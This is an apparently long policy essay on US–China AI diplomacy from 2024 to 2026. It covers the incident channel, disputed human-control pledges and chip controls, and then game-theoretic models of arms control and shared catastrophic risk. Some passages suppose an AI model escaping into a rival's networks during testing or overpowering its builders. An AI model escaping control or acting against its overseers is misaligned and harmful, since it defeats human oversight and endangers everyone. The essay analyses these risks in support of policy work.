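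China's offer to help poorer countries with AI is also a bid for influence. Countries that build on Chinese models and equipment become customers, which is a concern in the American plan. But help for poorer countries was part of what made the ozone treaty work, and China is the one offering it for AI.

In its papers on military AI, China calls for restraint, especially by great powers. Its 2021 position paper warned that AI could lead to strategic miscalculation, weaken trust and escalate conflicts, and urged major countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. That advice suits a country that expects to be behind. But in his 2022 report to the Communist Party congress, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

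China took a narrow view of what should be prohibited in a later paper, which it submitted to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2022. The paper described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates with no human involvement from start to finish, cannot be switched off, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that take it beyond what people expected. Few armies would want a weapon that met all five conditions, and a drone that picks its own targets but can be switched off would not meet them.

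### How American conduct differs from 1987

In 2026 American negotiators proposed a way to exchange warnings about AI, whereas in 1987 they had proposed a freeze, scheduled cuts and regular reviews for ozone-depleting chemicals. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, limited the scope of the talks when he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also reports that Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and that the United States had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

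Trade restrictions on AI chips serve a different purpose from those in the ozone treaty, which countries could avoid by joining. Under the US chip rules, China cannot regain access to the best chips by accepting limits on its AI. The nearest recent equivalent to the ozone treaty's approach was a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It let many countries get more chips if their governments or companies accepted security conditions, but it excluded China whatever China did. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

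Chip controls could still work as the ozone restrictions did. The United States has chips that China wants, an advantage it did not have with refrigerants in 1987. But a restriction draws a country into an agreement only if there is an agreement to join and the country believes that joining would end the restriction. Sullivan's stated aim of the largest possible lead gives Beijing reason to doubt that joining would end the chip controls.

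The United States also asks much less of itself on AI than it did on ozone. In 1987 it offered to cut its own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, while Congress and the courts were threatening deeper cuts at home. On 10 November 2026, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would not require either country to delay a model that failed a test.

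In the ozone talks, the United States asked for cuts while the Soviet Union wanted room to expand its chemical industry. On AI, the United States and its rival have partly switched roles, with Xi asking for safeguards and Trump resisting them. But Xi has not publicly offered to cap what Chinese laboratories may train or to let foreigners check. General calls for restraint are easy for him to make because the United States has more to restrain. American officials would learn more about Chinese intentions by proposing a specific limit than by reading Xi's speeches, but so far they have shown no wish to propose one.

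### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks lasted a day and produced no joint statement. The first agreement came on 16 November 2024, when President Biden met President Xi in Lima. According to the White House readout, both leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly.

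The sentence on nuclear weapons is clear, and both governments put it on record. It committed the United States to nothing new, because the United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop". It also covers only the decision itself. AI could still interpret the radar data used to warn a president of an attack, or draw up the options for a response, so a human could make the final choice based on a machine's mistake. Lonergan raises this wider problem as both countries build AI into the systems that inform military decisions.

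Talks then lapsed until Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) records that the two leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". According to the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, the Chinese version added that the relationship should prevent "a zero-sum game", in which one side's gain is the other's loss. These phrases express a hope about the whole relationship and do not commit either country to anything on AI.

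The summit led to a new round of official talks on AI safety, but few details had appeared two months later, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Concern had grown in Washington and Beijing over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Outside experts disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai described it as moving AI into a more pragmatic framework, while *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford's DigiChina forum, described the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

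The United States and China kept competing around the time of the visit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American measures against China from that period, including a memo in which Kratsios alleged "industrial-scale" efforts by Chinese organisations to steal the most advanced American AI.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The American side proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would also notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Bessent said he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers".

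Both governments published what the leaders then agreed. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight items. It commits the two countries to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American fact sheet contains nearly the same commitments.

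According to the White House, the leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but China's list still calls it AI. The difference is probably harmless, although two governments that cannot agree on a name may also struggle to agree on what counts as an incident, which the American text does not define. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody had explained what each side would have to tell the other.

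The definition matters because the most useful warnings are the most awkward to give. Suppose an American model escaped into Chinese networks during a test. A quick call from Washington could stop Beijing from treating the escape as an attack, but the call would also reveal what the model could do, and perhaps a weakness in the laboratory that built it. Without a definition, each government can decide afterwards that an embarrassing event did not require a warning.

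A second commitment has received less attention. The Chinese list says, below its eight items, that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. This commitment does not mention AI, but if an autonomous weapon did something nobody had ordered, the armed forces would probably need a communication line sooner than the Treasury would.

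### Shenzhen and the unwritten agreement

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The only agreement it records between the two sides was to map out an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It does not say whether the AI exchange due that month took place.

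Trump, by contrast, publicly warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He also said the two sides had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he didn't say what they were, according to columnist Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The next day Bessent announced something more specific. He told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and presented this as one of the main achievements of the trip. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent also described it in more than one way during the same interview, and the wordings would cover very different things:

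| Wording | Source | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | US readout, November 2024 | Nuclear use only |
| AI "always remains under human control" | Xi, November 2026 | All AI, as a general aim |
| Humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes | Bessent, November 2026 | Potentially every shot by an automatic weapon |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Bessent, November 2026 | The start of a large operation |

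If the agreement covers any military decision, it could apply to air-defence systems that already shoot down missiles by themselves. It would then go well beyond the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and leaves commanders some discretion over what is appropriate. An agreement that covers only the launch of major operations would change almost nothing, because a general who orders ten thousand drones into battle is involved in the launch even if the drones then select every target. This narrower version fits both armed forces' plans much better, including the Pentagon's plans for its new Autonomous Warfare Command.

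There are reasons to doubt that the leaders settled on either. Bessent runs the Treasury, not the armed forces, and had reason to present the trip as a success. China's government likes to present itself as the more responsible power on AI, so it had good reason to publicise such a promise, yet Xinhua did not mention one. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that Trump and Xi said similar things about human control and Bessent reported this as an agreement. What they said could still be useful if officials turn it into a written agreement. The leaders expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

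### Confidence-building or arms control

Before the Shenzhen meeting, the political scientist Lonergan wrote that the September steps would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and that they included no enforcement or verification. She therefore classed them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, which reduces the risk of accidental escalation.

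She is right about September. The nuclear statement of 2024 and Bessent's account of Shenzhen are harder to classify, because both concern use, and a limit on use can be arms control. But neither provides any means of checking compliance. An inspector can count missiles, but would find it very hard to prove after a strike whether an officer had thought about a machine's recommendation or just pressed a button. A promise that nobody can check works mainly by influencing what armed forces train for and what they would be ashamed to admit.

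Supporters of dialogue want it for different reasons. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, told an Asia Society event in July that talking gives Washington "visibility into where China is going". She also asked how the United States could otherwise understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. That argument suits an American audience, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to disclose less. If both sides treat the dialogue as a way to gather intelligence, they will send people who say little.

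Others want binding limits, such as Scher's proposed treaty against superintelligence, but the two years of talks have produced none. Britain's planned "Manchester Compact", announced on 30 November, is more modest but would add risk disclosure and independent checks to the principle of human control.

Opponents of a treaty, such as the National Institute for Public Policy, think any limit would favour Beijing, which would gain from a general slowdown and might cheat. It is hard to dispute that China would gain from an equal pause, but the effect of a limit depends on its terms, and chip controls already slow only China. Neither worry applies to what the two governments have agreed so far. An incident channel does not slow American laboratories, and China gains little by cheating on a promise to exchange views. The possible risk is that methods for testing whether a model can break into networks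 might help a Chinese laboratory build one that can, so American officials have some reason to be careful about which "best practices" they share.

Chinese state media and commentators were also suspicious of Washington. Asia Times reports that they thought it wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They expected the United States to tighten its controls whatever happened, and it did so with the November rule.

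### What fear of falling behind has prevented

The American and Chinese governments fear falling behind, but they still talk to each other, even about the most dangerous weapons. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi also discussed nuclear arms and Ukraine with Vladimir Putin for more than an hour, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026). The two governments have also agreed in principle not to hand nuclear launch to a machine. No president is eager to do that, so neither side gave up an advantage by promising not to.

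The evidence that AI's military and strategic value has prevented further agreement is strongest for the United States. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His reluctance is what premise 4 predicts, and he would have to approve a treaty.

Besides rivalry with China, the administration's views on governance and regulation are an obstacle. Kratsios objected to global governance as such, and an administration that dislikes international authority might refuse an AI treaty even if China were ten years behind. Trump also expects regulation to hold back innovation, and that objection applies to domestic rules as much as foreign ones. An American government with other views could fear China just as much and still seek limits on both countries. Reagan overruled most of his own agencies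 on the ozone treaty with one decision in 1987.

Less is known about what holds China back. Lonergan notes that its leaders worry about AI as a threat to the Communist Party's security and to international stability. That gives them a reason to want to control the technology at home whatever the Americans do. They may also be content to call for safeguards that they expect Washington to refuse. Nobody has proposed a specific limit with inspections to them, so there is no evidence yet that they would accept one.

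## Relative gains: why a rival's benefit can block an agreement

A government may turn down an agreement that would leave its country better off. According to Premise 4, it may fear that its rival might cheat undetected, or might keep every promise and still gain more. Inspections could ease the fear of cheating but would not make the gains more equal. President Trump was worried about unequal gains when he said he was reluctant to add AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Political scientists developed much of the theory behind both fears between 1978 and 1993. They disagreed about how often these fears prevent agreement, and their reasons help to explain why a treaty was easier to reach for ozone than for AI.

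### The security dilemma

There is no world government to make states keep their promises. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how this can set states against each other even when all of them only want to keep what they have. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but a navy that could keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies. The halon that put out fires in military tanks was more like the window bars. AI that finds flaws in software is more like the navy, because a state can use it to repair its own networks or to break into a rival's.

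Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, they would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memo favoured building and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, which an agreement could have achieved.

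Two simple games help separate the motives involved. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does. But if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. In the Stag Hunt, a group can catch a stag only if everyone helps. Each hunter would rather share the stag than catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who doubts the others will still go after the rabbit.

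If the American and Chinese governments both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, they are in a Stag Hunt, and reassuring each other might be enough to reach an agreement. If each would most like to advance while the other holds back, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an agreement needs some way to deter cheating. American policy looks more like the Prisoner's Dilemma, since Jake Sullivan's stated aim was "as large of a lead as possible". China's public statements would fit a Stag Hunt, but nobody has tested them with a specific proposal.

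According to Jervis, cooperation becomes more likely when states lose little by being cheated, gain little by cheating, and have a lot to lose if cooperation breaks down. He thought the fear of being exploited was the main driver of the security dilemma. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does.

Americans argued over this point when they considered a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then called "the super". Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." People who expect AI to give one country a decisive lead make a similar argument. If Scharre is right that armed forces take years to make use of new models, a country that fell behind would have more time to respond.

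A state also has to worry about what its rival will want later, because leaders cannot bind their successors. The Trump administration withdrew the Biden administration's chip export rule four months after it was published. This gives foreign governments a recent reason to doubt that an American promise on AI would outlast the president who made it.

### Why security is harder than trade

States cooperate extensively on trade and money without a world government, so the lack of one cannot fully explain why cooperation on security is harder. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, drew on Jervis's work of 1978 and 1982 to explain the difference. A state that keeps a security agreement while its rival cheats can suffer a sudden and grave loss. It may also be unable to tell whether its rival is complying.

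Jervis had written that the best situation for cooperation is one where a state would not suffer much from a rival's cheating but would lose a lot in the long run if cooperation collapsed. Lipson thought this was more common in economics. A country that discovers a hidden trade barrier has usually lost some sales and can put up a barrier of its own, but it may have much less time to respond to hidden missiles. Lipson added that American and Soviet fears of a surprise attack had made cooperation on nuclear weapons harder just when it was most needed.

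Monitoring was also a recurrent obstacle. Opponents of SALT II, a 1979 agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, stressed how hard it would be to check Soviet compliance without inspectors on the ground. In trade, by contrast, governments had made some progress on monitoring. One of the main achievements of the Tokyo Round, a set of trade talks in the 1970s, was to make barriers other than tariffs more visible to foreign producers.

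The ozone treaty had poor monitoring, but governments could accept this because discovering a violation late carried little risk of sudden loss. The illegal Chinese CFCs were discovered eight years after the ban, but they did not leave any country open to attack.

An AI agreement would probably need better checks than the ozone treaty because discovering a violation late could do more harm. How much more would depend on what the AI was used for. A government could use a secretly trained hacking model as soon as it was ready, whereas a model for coordinating drones would still require drones and soldiers who knew how to use it.

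### Grieco's formula

Better checks cannot help if a government objects to what its rival would gain without cheating. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) defended realism, which explains world politics mainly by the distribution of power. He argued that liberal theorists had misunderstood how the lack of a world government inhibits cooperation. In his view, states care above all about stopping others from improving their relative position. A state may therefore refuse a partnership that would bring it large gains if it expects its partner to gain more.

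In the usual notation, Grieco's formula is:

*U = V − k(W − V)*

U is the value a state places on an agreement, V is its own gain and W is its rival's gain. The coefficient k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two gains. If k is zero, the state considers only its own gain.

Suppose an agreement would bring a state a gain of 6 and its rival a gain of 10. If k is the weight the state gives to the gap of 4, the agreement is worth 6 − 4k to the state, which accepts if k is below 1.5. At k = 2 the agreement is worth −2, and the state refuses even though it would have gained 6. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies, and higher between rivals.

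The formula allows more cooperation than Grieco's own summary of it suggests. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, took a case where a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7. The agreement is then worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, so it accepts, even though under Grieco's summary a state refuses whenever its partner gains more. Lieshout counted this as a flaw, since Grieco had meant to show that cooperation was harder than liberals thought. But it seems realistic that a state would accept a gap if its own gain was large enough.

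Lieshout's other, more serious criticism is that Grieco's condition leaves out the status quo, meaning what a state can expect if it does not sign. In 1993, for example, India signed an agreement with China that reaffirmed the position China had largely imposed on their disputed border after 1962. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, counts this as a relative loss for India, because China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. India signed anyway, presumably because refusing would not have brought the land back.

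Without an agreement, the two countries' positions in AI would keep changing, so the appeal of a treaty to American officials depends on their forecast. If they expect their lead to grow, even a limit that treats both countries equally would reduce that future lead. If they expect China to catch up soon, an agreement that froze the present gap would be a relative gain for the United States. Treasury Secretary Bessent's view that Chinese chips are probably many years behind makes a freeze look unattractive, whereas the short lag of open-weight models makes it look better.

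### How the gap makes cheating more tempting

Grieco's formula also affects whether states keep an agreement after signing it. Imagine two rivals that have agreed to limit a technology and must decide, round after round, whether to comply. The following payoffs are illustrative and do not describe any real treaty:

| What happens in a round | Payoff to a state | Payoff to its rival |
|---|---|---|
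| Both comply | 3 | 3 |
| Neither complies | 1 | 1 |
| The state cheats alone | 5 | 0 |
| The rival cheats alone | 0 | 5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Repeated rounds can change that because each side can punish the other later for cheating. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives the example of two countries that might leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's in return.

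When both states comply or both cheat, neither gains on the other, so sensitivity to the gap leaves the payoffs at 3 and 1. A state that cheats alone now values the result at 5 + 5k, because it values its lead over its rival as well as its own gain. The exploited state values the same result at −5k. With k at 1, cheating alone is worth 10 and being exploited is worth −5.

Suppose that after any cheating, the other side never complies again. Cheating then brings an extra 2 + 5k now and costs 2 in every later round. Let *w* be the weight that a state puts on a payoff in the next round, compared with the same payoff now. Complying is worthwhile when:

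*w ≥ (2 + 5k) ÷ (4 + 5k)*

If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the cheater collects its prize twice, and the required weight rises to the square root of that figure:

| Sensitivity to the gap (k) | Weight needed if the rival notices after one round | Weight needed if the rival notices after two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The weight reflects both patience and the chance of another round. If officials thought there was a one-in-four chance each round that the rivalry would end for good, the weight could be no higher than 0.75. A weight of 0.75 would sustain compliance at k = 0 but not at k = 1, even with quick detection. A belief that one side may soon win the AI race could therefore undermine an agreement before either side had won.

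A state that is more sensitive to the gap also needs more trust before it will risk complying. Suppose its rival will either punish cheating in the way described or cheat from the start, and the weight on the future is 0.9. At k = 0, the state should comply if it sees at least a 6 per cent chance that its rival is the honest kind. This threshold rises to 35 per cent at k = 1 and 65 per cent at k = 2. Lipson's point about sudden loss has a similar implication, since anything that makes being cheated worse raises the trust a state needs.

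A penalty can also deter cheating, even if countries don't care about the future. Suppose other countries immediately impose trade restrictions that reduce the cheater's payoff by *p*. Cheating alone is then worth (5 − p)(1 + k), and complying is worth 3. At k = 0, a penalty of 2 removes the incentive to cheat. The required penalty rises to 3.5 at k = 1 and 4 at k = 2. It never has to exceed 5, because at that level the cheater has no gain left and no lead over its rival.

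This gives some support to the ozone treaty's use of trade restrictions, which might still work between rivals if severe enough. But restrictions usually hurt the country that imposes them as well. If that country loses 1, the penalty needed at k = 1 rises from 3.5 to 4, because the cheater values the other side's loss. Restrictions on chips cost American companies sales, so a Chinese government that cared about the gap would be less deterred by them than if they hurt only China.

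The example assumes that the game stays the same from round to round, which may be wrong for AI. In Gan's model of a pause, the temptation to cheat grows the longer both sides comply, because both keep accumulating chips. Miller raises the deeper problem that a repeated game stops being a Prisoner's Dilemma if one side can eliminate the other, because nobody is left to retaliate. If AI could give one country that much power, no amount of concern for future payoffs would be enough to sustain cooperation. Nuclear deterrence makes such an outcome less likely, but a government that still believed it could happen would have little reason to rely on the threat of later punishment.

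### When a rival's gain is dangerous

Grieco's formula does not explain what determines k. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that states' concern with relative gains depends on the constraints they face. Miller explains the idea by comparing states with firms. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it has a monopoly or a hundred competitors, and they attribute differences in its behaviour to the market. Similarly, states could have the same basic aims everywhere but worry about a rival's gains only in some circumstances.

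In Powell's account, how much a rival's gain matters depends mainly on whether either side might use force. If a rival can turn its gain into military strength and might use it, gaining less now can lead to a loss later. If war would be so damaging that neither side would start one, a rival's extra gain does much less harm. On this reading, k summarizes the danger a state faces, and it can differ by subject even between the same two countries.

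The ozone treaty fits Powell's account well. A government highly sensitive to Soviet gains would have fought the clause that let the Soviet Union finish its planned factories. The Americans could accept it because extra refrigerant posed no military threat. The treaty was weaker on halons, which both countries' armed forces valued.

AI agreements would vary in the same way. A channel for reporting incidents gives neither country much it could use against the other, and the two governments have agreed to set one up. A cap on training would affect hacking, weapons design and economic growth, and they have not seriously discussed one. Powell's argument would predict this pattern, although the Trump administration's dislike of international regulation may also explain it.

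Nuclear deterrence should lower k by making an invasion too dangerous whatever happens in AI, but it probably does not lower k to zero. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. America's AI Action Plan suggests some, such as Chinese influence over technical standards and allies' dependence on Chinese technology. These concerns would remain even if war were impossible.

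Military strength can also matter without a war. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states whose weapons affect both whether they fight and how they settle their disputes. They can agree to limit military competition, but only up to a "war constraint", since each needs enough arms to keep the other from attacking. Unlike in Jervis's account, competition can be wasteful even when the states know each other's territorial aims. If AI worked like the weapons in this model, better information about Chinese intentions would not remove all of America's reasons to stay ahead, though it might still allow a partial limit.

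### Two rivals or many

How much concern with relative gains impedes cooperation depends on the number of rivals as well as the danger they pose. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but matters less when more states are involved. It also matters much less if the states were not in a Prisoner's Dilemma to begin with.

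Adding a third state to the earlier example shows why an agreement can be easier to reach when more states are involved. The first state gains 6 from an agreement and its partner gains 10, while another rival stays out and gains nothing. If the first state measures itself against the average of the other two, which is 5, it comes out ahead and accepts however high k is. Refusing would also give up its gain over the rival outside the agreement.

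This holds only if the state cares about all its rivals equally. If it fears only its partner, the third country makes no difference, and the state still refuses once k reaches 1.5. Grieco objected in 1993 that Snidal's assumptions allowed Snidal to avoid the realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that did not depend on the assumptions Grieco had criticised.

Mosher (2003) later challenged two other assumptions in this line of work, arguing that states compare gains in percentage terms and that the number of states now grows when an existing one breaks up. The second argument would not apply to a third AI power that emerged by catching up with the United States and China.

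The ozone talks were easier because dozens of countries took part and the two largest producers, the United States and the European Community, were allies. The hardest bargaining was still between those two, which fits Snidal's suggestion that relative gains may affect cooperation when a few states are central, but they feared losing sales. Neither condition holds for AI, where two countries lead and each is the other's main military rival.

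Bringing more countries into an AI treaty may not do much to ease the rivals' concerns about relative gains. China's AI partnerships with 28 nations do not make American officials less worried about China, and might make them more worried. Other countries would matter more if they could build frontier AI themselves, or if they controlled supplies that both rivals needed.

### What institutions can change

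Liberal theorists, often called neoliberals in this debate, agree with realists that states pursue their own interests and have no world government to protect them. *Integrating theories of international regimes* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 2000) summarises their argument that states often miss out on agreements that would benefit all of them because they cannot rely on each other's promises. In this view, international rules and organisations help by making states' behaviour easier to see and by tying one round of cooperation to the next. A state that breaks its word also finds it harder to join later agreements. Such arrangements exist in security, as with the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and in the environment, as with the ozone treaty.

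Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, notes that the same lack of central authority has led to both arms races and arms control, and to both trade wars and tariff truces. Realists therefore need to explain why this lack of authority prevents agreement in some cases and not others. Powell answers that it depends on how useful force is, which is also compatible with the liberal view.

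The liberal reply is most convincing on cheating. In the example, an institution that cut the time to detection from two rounds to one would lower the weight needed at k = 1 from 0.88 to 0.78. A more detailed AI treaty might achieve something similar, if its members could find a way to check computing power without exposing military secrets. A state needs to be "as confident as the true state of affairs justifies", a phrase Lipson quotes from Thomas Schelling.

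However, information does not shrink the gap between 6 and 10. Miller accepts that institutions can supply information and make promises more credible, but complains that liberals rely on institutions without explaining enough about how they work, much as realists do with anarchy.

Negotiators can sometimes close the gap by changing the terms. If the rival handed over 2 of its 10, both sides would gain 8, and neither would refuse at any value of k. Governments do this in practice. Lipson notes that the United States "bought" Japan's entry into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, by giving trade concessions to several European countries.

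The American government's demand for a quarter of the proceeds from H200 chip sales to China may have had a similar effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a sale is worth 1 to the United States and 3 to China. The United States would sell only if k was below 0.5. If China paid half a unit back to the United States, the gains would be 1.5 and 2.5, and the United States would sell at any k below 1.5. But money is poor compensation for lost military strength. A government that feared Chinese hacking would probably prefer a higher limit for its own laboratories, which China would have reason to reject.

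Such disputes over terms can prevent an agreement even when both sides would keep it. Fearon's 1998 article separates choosing a deal from enforcing it. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have more to lose by cheating, so enforcement becomes easier. But they also have to live with the terms for longer, so they have more reason to hold out for better ones. The United States and China would have reason to argue for years over a permanent ratio between their computing power.

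Fearon lists the Montreal Protocol among the agreements that became possible when new ideas or firmer science showed leaders what they could gain. Countries that wanted deeper cuts could also accept a modest start in 1987 because the treaty provided for regular reviews. An AI agreement could use short terms and scheduled renegotiation for the same purpose. But if either side expected the next round of talks to fail, it would have less reason to comply with the current agreement.

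## Whether a danger shared by rivals restores the motive to cooperate

A country has less reason to worry about a rival's gains if the race for those gains could ruin them both. Unlike a missile, which harms the country it hits, ozone loss harms everyone, including the people who made the CFCs. AI would be more like ozone loss if a race ended in loss of control, where people could no longer stop or correct a very capable AI system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses this danger alongside the risks of being overtaken and of starting a war, which earlier arms races also carried.

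This is the best reply to premise 4, but it works only if both governments think the danger is large and each believes that the other thinks so too.

### Adding a shared loss to the example

In the earlier example, two rivals get 3 each if both comply with a limit and 1 each if neither does. A state that cheats alone gets 5 and leaves its rival with 0. Suppose now that if either side races, both lose a further amount D. This is an expected loss, so a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost 100 counts as 10. With k as the weight a state gives to the gap between its own gain and its rival's, the outcomes are worth this much to it:

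| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | −5k − D |
| State races | 5 + 5k − D | 1 − D |

If the rival holds back, racing is worthwhile only while D is below 2 + 5k. A state that counts only its own gain (k = 0) is no longer tempted to race once D exceeds 2. At k = 1, D has to exceed 7, because the state also values its lead over the rival, and the shared loss does not reduce that lead.

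If the rival races, D makes no difference because the state suffers the loss either way, and racing leaves it better off by 1 + 5k. Above the threshold, there are therefore two stable outcomes, as in the Stag Hunt. Either both sides hold back or both race, and in each case neither can do better by changing course alone.

A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least (1 + 5k) ÷ (D − 1):

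| Shared loss (D) | Chance needed at k = 0 | Chance needed at k = 1 | Chance needed at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | races regardless | races regardless |
| 10 | 11% | 67% | races regardless |
| 20 | 5% | 32% | 58% |

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives a similar threshold from the chance of winning. Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 10 and second is worth 2. Two countries that develop it at the same speed each have an even chance of being first, but one that speeds up alone has an 80 per cent chance. Speeding up alone then brings an expected gain of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so mutual restraint becomes stable once the shared loss exceeds this.

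The model also includes the money that countries earn from AI before AGI arrives. Suppose the shared loss exceeds the benefit of speeding up by 2, but faster development earns an extra 0.5 in every round without AGI. If both countries must choose a speed and stick to it, mutual restraint is stable only when the chance of AGI arriving in any round is above 20 per cent. The danger might therefore give governments a reason to hold back only when AGI was close, which would leave them little time to negotiate.

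### Why the prize and the danger may grow together

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this assumption but argue that the race would also endanger the country. An AI that could overpower every army could also overpower the country that built it. It would probably have to improve very fast to give one country such a lead, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. A nuclear-armed rival that saw the lead coming might attack the data centres first. Even if none of this happened, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to seize power at home.

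This is a good answer to someone who expects a decisive lead. It is less persuasive to an official who expects AI to bring more ordinary gains, such as better hacking and faster economic growth, because the arguments for an enormous danger and an enormous prize rest on the same assumption.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their table swaps these last two payoffs, which would contradict their text.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11 per cent chance that its rival will, so they conclude that even far from perfect inspections could be enough. At k = 1 the figure rises to 33 per cent.

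They also explain how a government that took the danger seriously could build superintelligence anyway. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build. But if a Chinese system also has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, holding back would leave only a 2 per cent risk of that disaster. Building would therefore halve the danger to the United States but make the danger to humanity five times as large.

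How much a country wants to win also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes that winning is worth no more than 1.5 times as much as cooperation, and that the risk of catastrophe without coordination is about 10 per cent. On those assumptions, a state would need odds of about 3 to 1 in its favour before defecting made sense. This fits a simple calculation in which cooperation is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, since a 74 per cent chance of winning is then worth 0.9 × 1.5 × 0.74, or about 1. By the same calculation, if winning were worth ten times as much as cooperation, an 11 per cent chance of winning would be enough.

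### When a rival is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared danger deters nobody once a race is under way. In Tan's model, the first side to deploy AGI takes almost all the benefit if the system is safe, and both sides suffer if it is not. Because the disaster would be equally bad for leader and follower, its size does not affect each side's choice between leading and following.

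Suppose deployment costs 1, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and a disaster would cost each side 100. Each side would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than 1.25, but deployment is worth the risk only if AGI is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", which widens as the potential disaster gets worse.

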